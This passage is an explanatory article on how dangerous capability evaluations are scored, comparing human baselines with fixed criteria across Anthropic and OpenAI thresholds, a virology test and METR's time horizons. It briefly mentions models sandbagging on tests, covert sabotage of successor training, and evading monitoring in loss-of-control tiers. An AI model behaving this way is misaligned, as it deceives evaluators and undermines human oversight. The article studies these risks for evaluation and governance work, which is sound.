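# Should dangerous capability evaluations be scored against human baselines or fixed criteria?

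## What are dangerous capability evaluations, and what are the two ways to score them?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated hacking, and AI research that a model carries out by itself. AI companies run them on their own new models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run them too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for publishing the results, describes the tests as a key part of the companies' safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

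Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Evaluators also use red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Sometimes evaluators run controlled trials with human participants.

The trials measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. For example, researchers recruit biology novices, give some of them the model and the rest only ordinary tools such as internet search, and assign everyone the same laboratory task. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's overview of practice among leading developers, describes such trials as the most direct measure of risk widely available, though they cost too much to repeat for every model. So developers often use a benchmark instead. They reason that if a model can answer laboratory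 questions that most novices can't, it could probably help a novice solve those problems.

An *autonomy evaluation* tests what a model can do on its own over long tasks, especially in AI research and engineering. The evaluators give the model a computer, some tools and a goal, and leave it to work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, scores them against human experts' solutions on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks it built. Part of the worry behind these tests is that AI could bring on all the other dangers much sooner by speeding up AI research, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

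The results can delay a release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has two levels of concern, High and Critical. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also wants safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In July 2026, OpenAI treated three new models as High for hacking and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a month later the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

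In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how company frameworks like this one became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

### From a harm to a number

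A developer reasons from a harm to a benchmark score in three steps. It starts with a harm to prevent, such as a small group without specialist training releasing a dangerous pathogen. From that harm it derives a *capability threshold*, a description in words of the level of capability at which it would want stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. The last step is the *cut score*, the test score that separates one classification from another.

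Mistakes can enter at every step of an evaluation. The people who choose which harms to test for rely on past cases and expert guesses about future models, so scenarios nobody thought of go untested. Evaluators also tend to test one model at a time, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, while an attacker could take ideas from one model and practical details from another.

A threshold may be set on the wrong ability. Suppose experts agree that thinking up a new biological threat is the hard part, and a model is bad at it. The model might still give dangerous help with steps that nobody tested. A threshold can also be worded unclearly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's biology threshold for leaving unclear whether a model would cross it by enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

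A test is only a stand-in for the capability it is meant to measure. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people can do only the second, so a high multiple-choice score doesn't show whether a model could answer without the options. A low score can also mislead, because the model may have refused to answer, the testers may have prompted it badly, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging.

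Someone has to choose the cutoff score. In a made-up example of good practice from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer announces in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, will count as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A low score is informative because the questions are multiple-choice, which makes them easier than the real work. A score above 60% would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and a reason to test further. This is a *rule-out test*, which evaluators choose so that a low score is good evidence that a model is below a capability threshold.

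If the developer sets the line too high, it risks a *false negative*, which means classing a model as lacking a dangerous capability that it has. Setting the line too low risks *false positives*, the reverse error. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may prefer to send too many models for further testing, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an extra test. Anthropic admits in its current policy that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

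### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores

Educational psychologists had to work out what a score means long before anyone tested an AI model. During the Second World War, the American psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and compared each score with those of earlier trainees. That method suits choosing the best applicants for a limited number of places. After the war, Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students move through material in small steps and must get each step right before starting the next. It worked so well that nearly all the students finished near the top, which made ranking them against each other pointless.

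In a 1963 article, Glaser distinguished two ways to interpret a score. A *norm-referenced* interpretation compares a test-taker with a reference group. A *criterion-referenced* interpretation describes what the test-taker can do and is, in Glaser's words, "independent of reference to the performance of others". W. James Popham and T. R. Husek took up the idea in 1969, defining criterion-referenced measures as those that establish "an individual's status with respect to some criterion, i.e., performance standard".

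Popham later gave an example in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for ASCD, an American educators' association. Pupils spend a year on 250 hard-to-spell words and then take a test on a representative sample of them. The criterion-referenced interpretation is that a pupil who gets 90% right has mastered about 90% of the list. A norm-referenced interpretation could place the same pupil at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the norm group spells. Since one test supports both interpretations, Popham insists that the labels apply to interpretations and never to tests.

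The "criterion" is the domain of performance that the score describes, which in the spelling example is the list of 250 words. People still often take it to be the pass mark, such as the 90% at which a school might call a pupil proficient. The 1969 definition helped to start this confusion.

Scholars disagree about how the mistake arose. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, argues that Glaser borrowed the word "criterion" from older psychometrics, where it meant the real behaviour that a test should predict, such as a clerk's speed and accuracy at a cash register. Robert Mager's popular 1962 manual told teachers to attach a minimum acceptable performance to every objective, and Popham mixed the two. Popham concedes that the 1969 paper took no clear stance, but finds Glaser's 1963 article ambiguous as well. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, also finds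 two ideas in the article, absolute standards and specified behaviour. The text supports Popham and Livingston, since Glaser did once mention a need to specify "minimum levels of performance". According to Popham, most measurement specialists had settled on the domain meaning by the end of the 1970s.

A pass mark can look like a fixed criterion but rest entirely on a comparison with people. Glass gives two examples from the 1970s. California introduced an examination that let students over 16 leave high school early, and set the pass mark at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors. Arizona required a reading level of "9.0 grade-equivalent units", which was the median score of ninth-graders in September, though it sounds like a description of what a student can read. A developer does much the same thing if it writes a 60% pass mark into a policy because experts averaged 60%.

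A criterion-referenced score can be interpreted without a pass mark, but not without a clear account of what the questions cover, which a percentage alone doesn't provide. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean. A single benchmark may mix spelling, phonology and causal reasoning, and overall accuracy can hide which of them a model is good at.

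### Three comparisons with people

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a specified group of people, used as the comparison for a model's score. The phrase "compared with humans" can also mean two other things, and the three are easy to confuse.

The familiar comparison is with experts' scores on the same test. The Frontier Model Forum calls expert capability a natural threshold for ruling out risk. On its reasoning, if a novice with a model stays well below expert level on the key technical tasks, those tasks probably remain an obstacle. This assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. The comparison also depends on which experts took the test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, note that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while leading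 models had reached 85 to 88%. They warn that any such gap depends strongly on which people and questions are chosen.

The *control group* in an uplift trial is the group of people who work without the model. Evaluators subtract its results from those of the people who have the model. This comparison does not require experts. A model could outscore every virologist on a written test and still add little if novices could not carry out its advice or could have found it online, while a model well below expert level could add a great deal for people with no background knowledge.

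Evaluators can also use human performance to measure how long a task is. METR labels tasks by how long they take a skilled person and looks at how models' success rates fall as the tasks get longer. The label refers to human time, so a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes or never finish it. Romero and colleagues think hours are a good common scale for software problems, though they point out that the people whose times the scale is based on are again a narrow sample.

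Any of these reference groups can be fixed at a date or updated over time. Anthropic fixes one comparison at a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the OpenAI biology threshold quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* uses the tools available in 2021. If a control group may use whatever is online this year, the same model gives less uplift over it as everyday tools improve. Comparisons with other AI models shift fastest. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks unremarkable beside the last one while absolute capability rises to a worrying level. They consider human performance a steadier reference than the scores of recent models.

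### One score, two readings

Take an invented benchmark of 100 questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong. A model gets 60% and experts average 45%.

On a norm-referenced reading the model is 15 points better than the experts. If the developer's threshold is expert-level help, that is alarming.

On a criterion-referenced reading, the same score means that the model correctly answers 60% of questions of this kind. If the dangerous procedure involves five such problems, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs all five to be right, the novice's chance of success is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, assuming the model's errors are independent. A developer that had decided beforehand to act once novices would succeed half the time would need to see a score of about 87%, so 60% is far below its threshold and no cause for alarm.

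That reassuring conclusion assumes the novice gets only one try at each problem. A novice might instead be able to see when a fix has failed and ask again, for up to three attempts per problem. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of being right, the chance of solving any one problem is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and the chance of solving all five is about 72%. The developer should now act even though the score hasn't changed, because its assumption about how the novice works was wrong.

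The norm-referenced reading also depends on which experts set the baseline. If specialists who know this procedure better and average 75% replaced the experts, the model would score 15 points below expert level. That would look reassuring, but the model would give the novice exactly as much help as before.

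## What do current capability thresholds compare a model with?

The developer in that example was worried about expert-level help, so it compared the model with experts. Real developers word their capability thresholds differently and don't put test scores in them. Most thresholds describe either people a model would help or people whose work it would do. To turn such a description into a test, an evaluator has to know who those people are, how much difference the model must make, and what to measure the difference from. That starting point is the *counterfactual*, the situation in which people don't have the model.

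### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the current version on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons.

The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds, for weapons that are not novel, covers significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic specifies who gets the help, but not whose expertise the model would replace or what tools these people would otherwise have. It indicates how much help is required only with the word "significantly".

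The word "significant" can be read in more than one way. Suppose that in an uplift trial, 2 in 100 novices finish a laboratory task without the model, and 10 in 100 finish it with the model. Five times as many people succeed, which sounds significant, but 90 in 100 still fail, which a developer could find reassuring. The threshold doesn't specify which figure matters.

For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace a rare specialist. It considers a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from top universities, trying to develop a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists. The model crosses the threshold if the team could use it instead to do the whole job, from design to release. Anthropic's counterfactual is a world with only the best AI models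 of 2023.

This description is much more detailed than the one for existing weapons. It even specifies how much the model has to help, which is enough that the team no longer needs the specialist.

Another threshold makes no comparison with people. It covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are capable of carrying out sabotage alone and in secret that would make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors. Anthropic calls this a "capability or usage threshold" because two identical models could fall on opposite sides of it if one company gave its copy access to its training systems and another didn't.

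The last threshold, for automated research, in principle covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. A model can cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (up to five times what the people cost). The reference group is the company's own staff, so the standard depends on whom it employs, and it also depends on prices. A model that could do all the work at eight times the staff's cost would be below the threshold, but would cross it if its running cost halved, even if it became no more capable.

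### What "double the rate of progress" means

The other way to cross the research threshold is for AI progress to speed up. Anthropic would have to observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would expect without much help from AI. The new rate would also have to be twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

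In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in an ordinary year use 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get 3 times as much out of each unit. Together these have the same effect as 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power, which Anthropic calls a 9× "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means making two ordinary years of progress in one. Because each year's growth multiplies the last, that is a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, not 18.

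This is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose automated research speeds up only the algorithms, while computing power still triples each year because chips and data centres take time to build. To reach 81, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year. That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so with these numbers AI would have to triple the speed of the part of the work it affects.

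Doubling researchers' productivity would not by itself meet the threshold, since twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April because the previous wording allowed either interpretation.

The July version also covers a more unusual case, in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose other sources of progress begin to run out, so that the yearly scale-up would fall from 9 times to 3 times without AI tools, but the tools bring it back up to 9. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since 9 = 3 × 3, yet progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because the trend might well continue at the same speed. Progress must therefore be faster than its historical rate, as well as faster than it would be without AI tools.

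The word "expect" has already affected one determination. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold because of what it expects from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI has used version 2 of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. The framework has a High and a Critical threshold in each of three categories: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it was still applying the existing wording in September 2026, when it classed Astra as Critical for hacking in *Path to Astra*.

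OpenAI rates a model High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, much like Anthropic's science graduate. But OpenAI also specifies that the novice would otherwise have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT appeared late in 2022, so this novice has no chatbot. The team in Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold has the best models of 2023, which included GPT-4, so a new model has less to add.

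A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could use laboratory equipment to make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish with no person involved. Anthropic's threshold depends instead on whether a team could use the model in place of an expert. A model that helped a leading virologist achieve something new, but was useless without the virologist, might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's.

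OpenAI defines its hacking thresholds by the tasks a model can do. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. Evaluators can test for these abilities directly, without measuring how good human hackers are, but they still have to decide what counts as "reasonably" well defended.

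The hacking thresholds still rest on a counterfactual, because OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools such as those available in 2021.

For AI self-improvement, a model is rated High if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is the same as giving each of them an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Applying this standard requires some idea of how much such an assistant would speed the researchers up, even though it sounds fixed. Arizona's reading standard had the same feature.

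The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI gives two signs of it. The first is a research agent better than human scientists, and the second is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in only 4 weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal speed, and OpenAI's is progress at five times. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress is a ninefold scale-up, so two years of progress in one would be a scale-up of 81 times, and five years in one would be 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counts the time between generations of models and Anthropic looks at capabilities overall. Still, progress could speed up enough to cross Anthropic's threshold long before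 OpenAI's.

### The European code and Google DeepMind

The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". A template from METR (2025), based mainly on the code's safety chapter, provides example language and blanks for a company to fill in. In a later edition (METR, 2025), the company compares the results of its risk assessment with "systemic risk tiers". The standard a model is compared with therefore depends a good deal on how each company words its tiers.

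OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the European code, contains its tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, the second and third tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By contrast, the definition it uses for the code includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI has kept the same thresholds, although preventing these smaller disasters as well would presumably call for lower ones.

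The counterfactual is also somewhat unclear. OpenAI describes the second tier as help beyond the tools of 2021. Its example is information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, but OpenAI gives no date for that comparison. As more information goes online, a model's help could still go beyond the tools of 2021 but no longer fit the example.

The tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, compare the model directly with experts. In the lowest tier, the model cannot work nearly as well as expert humans. In the middle tier, it has roughly the impact of an expert doing complex, sustained tasks, and in the highest it is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects. The two upper tiers also require that the model be able to evade monitoring. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory. If experts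 became more productive, perhaps through better AI assistants, a model would have to do more to reach the same tier.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, at version 3.1 since April 2026, has Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) uses to identify the threats that need the most rigorous safeguards. The company has since added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges the tracked levels an improvement but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little accountability to outsiders. The same criticism applies to several of the thresholds above. For example, only Anthropic can easily find out whether a model could replace its research staff.

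### Are these fixed criteria in human units?

The table lists the ten thresholds in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They may not all be fixed criteria that simply use people as a unit of measurement, as horsepower uses horses.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Human work replaced | Counterfactual | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: existing weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | Not stated | "Significantly" |
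| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | A world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 | The team can do without the specialist |
| Anthropic: sabotage | Nobody | None | Not stated | Substantially higher odds of catastrophe |
| Anthropic: AI research | Anthropic | All its research staff | Progress without much AI help | Up to 5 times the cost, or twice the rate |
| OpenAI: biology, High | Novices | Not stated | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" |
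| OpenAI: biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody | All human work, if the model acts alone | Not stated | A new threat, or the full process |
| OpenAI: hacking, High | Not stated | Work that limits the scale of attacks | Existing bottlenecks | Bottlenecks removed |
| OpenAI: hacking, Critical | Not stated | All human work | Not stated | Many well-defended systems, or a whole new attack |
| OpenAI: AI research, High | OpenAI's researchers | A mid-career research engineer | The same researchers in 2024 | One assistant each |
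| OpenAI: AI research, Critical | Not stated | A research scientist | Speed of progress in 2024 | Superhuman, or 5 times as fast |

Seven of the ten thresholds use a person or a group of people as the unit of comparison. The exceptions are Anthropic's sabotage threshold and OpenAI's two hacking thresholds. Three of the seven also include an alternative criterion that doesn't use this unit: Anthropic's doubled rate of progress, OpenAI's fivefold rate, and a model making a biological threat by itself. The two rate criteria use the history of AI as the comparison rather than anyone's performance.

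As written, the seven thresholds are criterion-referenced in Glaser's sense. For example, a threshold about weapons depends on whether the model enables a science graduate to make one, regardless of how the model ranks among science graduates. But evaluators still need measurements of people, and the kind they need depends on the role those people play in the threshold. They need an uplift trial if the threshold is about helping novices, and they need to find out what a specialist contributes if it is about replacing one.

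The thresholds are also only partly fixed. Some comparisons are tied to a specific year (2021, 2023 or 2024), but other wording depends on current conditions. OpenAI refers to "existing" bottlenecks, and Anthropic to expertise that is "currently" the main barrier to novel weapons. If cheap laboratory services made another step the main barrier, a model that could replace the specialist might no longer fit Anthropic's description.

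### What experts want from thresholds

In the autumn of 2024, before either company adopted its present wording, researchers from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD asked specialists what thresholds should be like. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 166 of the 379 people invited, most of whom belonged to an OECD network of AI experts. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a good tool, but some participants volunteered doubts about that.

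Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47) and enforceable (1.46). They were much less interested in numbers, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative or at least give ranges, the highest share of neutral answers in the survey. These preferences are hard to reconcile, because an outsider can't easily verify that a model helps novices "significantly" unless someone has defined the word numerically.

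The least popular option was for AI companies alone to set the thresholds (−1.43). Leaving it to companies for now and to governments later scored slightly higher (−1.03), and governments alone also scored below zero (−0.42). Participants preferred panels drawn from several groups and strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). Anthropic and OpenAI each write the thresholds for their own models.

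Schuett and colleagues found no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold. The most popular suggested method was to base capability thresholds on threat models, which are accounts of how a specific harm could come about. Basing them on studies of human uplift had less support. This ranking favours starting from the harm, then using comparisons with people to find out whether a model could cause it.

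Participants from outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should be derived from a level of risk that society would find unacceptable (0.70), while those in the private sector were close to neutral (−0.08). Private-sector participants were also less inclined to agree that the limitations of today's evaluations make thresholds hard to set and apply (0.67, against 1.46 for everyone else).

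## How are human baselines measured, and how accurate are they?

Uplift trials cost too much to run for every model, so evaluators often measure people in cheaper ways. They either give experts the same test as the model and compare the scores, or time skilled people on a task and treat the time as a measure of its difficulty. The Virology Capabilities Test is a prominent example of a shared test, and METR's time horizon is the main example of timing people.

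### Experts on the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well models can troubleshoot virology lab work. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material but cover methods that have ordinary scientific uses and could also help an attacker. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, of which 172 require images.

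Götting and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test, also gave it to expert virologists. The experts averaged 22.1%, even though each answered only questions from their own specialties and could use the internet.

The marking probably explains a good part of that low score. Each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the correct ones. Suppose a question has five statements, and an expert judges each of them correctly 74% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%, which is about the average score.

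The format changes models' scores too. OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 used an easier version with a single correct answer to each question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden a real difference, possibly because both models had reached the highest score at which it was still informative.

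The o3 model scored 44%, twice the experts' average. This is more impressive because the experts only got questions matched to their specialties, while o3 had to answer questions from all their fields. The experts would presumably have done worse on questions outside their own fields. Even so, a written test can't measure how much o3 would help a novice.

Newer models are harder to compare with the experts' 22.1% average, which covers the full test. The November 2026 results for the Beam model use only the 107 questions without images, so that average is no longer the right baseline. SecureBio's related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has its own baseline, also from experts who answered questions tailored to their fields, and a score of 31% beats the median expert. The *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks Beam first, but only one percentage point separates the top five models.

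### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest were multiple-choice questions that people answer in seconds, such as which of four files is likely to contain a password. One of the longest, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, is about eight hours' work for a person.

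For most of the longer tasks, METR timed contractors who had an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The contractors worked in the same computer environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other contractors.

METR then took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. On HCAST, the largest group of tasks, about 460 attempts gave 286 usable successes. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks.

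"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" set the length of every task in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, at eight hours. It counted a model as successful if the model reached the average score of people who had worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a curve to the results, using this formula:

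chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

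Suppose a model completes 90% of 15-minute tasks, 70% of one-hour tasks, 30% of four-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks. Each task length is four times the one before, so the lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A curve fitted to these success rates crosses 50% midway between one hour and four hours on that scale, which is two hours. The model's time horizon is therefore two hours, although none of the tasks was that long.

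A 50% success rate is of little use to someone who needs a job done. On the same curve, the invented model reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 34 minutes. The gap was even wider for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A developer that wrote "a time horizon of one hour" into a policy would also need to specify the success rate.

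Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against the models' release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Which way the errors go

METR discards failed attempts when it calculates how long tasks take humans. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and the other two give up after 8 hours each. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3 hours. Counting the failed attempts as if they had succeeded at 8 hours would raise the mean to 4.9 hours, and even that is too low, because those two people would have needed more than 8 hours.

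Leaving out failures therefore makes tasks look shorter than they are. A model that completes this task gets credit for 3 hours of human work when it deserves at least 4.9, so its horizon comes out too low. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Similarly, if evaluators drop experts who gave up on a shared test, the expert average rises and the model looks weaker by comparison.

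Low motivation has the opposite effect. Bored or badly paid people work slowly and guess more, so tasks seem longer, expert scores fall and the model looks better than it should. METR pays bonuses to guard against this.

Unequal tools can bias the comparison either way. If contractors work in an unfamiliar environment without their usual software, they will be slower than normal, and the model's time horizon will be overestimated. On a written test, a model without internet access would be at a disadvantage against experts who could search for answers. METR gives people and models the same environment and excludes attempts in which people used AI tools that its rules did not allow.

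A human baseline also depends on how well the people being timed already know the work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix some real problems in METR's own software as its maintainers, who already knew the code. The models' performance was consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's horizon is therefore based on how long tasks take a skilled newcomer. If a capability threshold is about replacing a company's own researchers, contractors' times could make a model seem much closer to the threshold than it is.

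| Problem with the baseline | Expert scores | Human task times | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators count only successful people | Too high | Too short | Too weak |
| People have little motivation | Too low | Too long | Too strong |
| People have worse tools than the model | Too low | Too long | Too strong |
| People know less than the group in the threshold | Too low | Too long | Too strong |

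A developer that mainly wants to avoid false negatives should worry especially about the first row, since the other three rows make false positives more likely.

### Tasks too long to time

By early 2026, METR was running short of hard tasks. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January, METR (2026) had already expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

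In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the models having nearly saturated the test. A developer could not have used this result to determine whether the model was above or below a cut score of one eight-hour day or a 40-hour working week, because both fall within the interval.

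Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. If METR added 30 tasks that each take a working month (167 hours) and had four people attempt each one, the attempts would take 4 × 167 × 30 = 20,040 hours, about eight times the original total. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that would cost about $2 million.

The cost would rise if METR needed four *successful* attempts at each task. At HCAST's success rate of about 62%, it would need between six and seven people per task, and the total could reach $3.2 million. People may well fail more often on month-long tasks than on HCAST's, though some would give up early and cost less.

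A cheaper alternative to timing people is to ask an expert how long a task would take. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228-task collection, because it had no valid measured time for those tasks. Estimates are more common for the longest tasks, according to Cotra, and those tasks matter most for the newest models.

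Guessing how long tasks take humans can distort the trend as well as individual horizons. Kwa and colleagues tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for which annotators had estimated the human times. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for the same period on METR's own tasks. The researchers think the annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which would make the older, weaker models look worse than they were and progress look faster. Overestimating the longest tasks would also make progress look faster, because the newest models would look better than they are.

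### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than the tasks in the original collection, as well as some that were more open-ended.

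*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original study's seven-month doubling time.

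Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored these considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

The gap may be partly due to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding, which works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses what to study next.

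One threshold for AI research is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists. To do that, a model would have to choose promising questions and notice when a result is misleading. A week-long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence that it can do these things.

A time horizon is also hard to define for this kind of work. METR needs to know whether an attempt succeeded before it can use the time, and people may disagree about whether an evaluation is useful or a philosophical argument is good. Having researchers score the work avoids the need for a time, but the result then depends on who scores it.

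### Critics of the time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question whether an hour means the same thing all along METR's scale. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI from the models' successes and failures, then compared this with the human times. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes.

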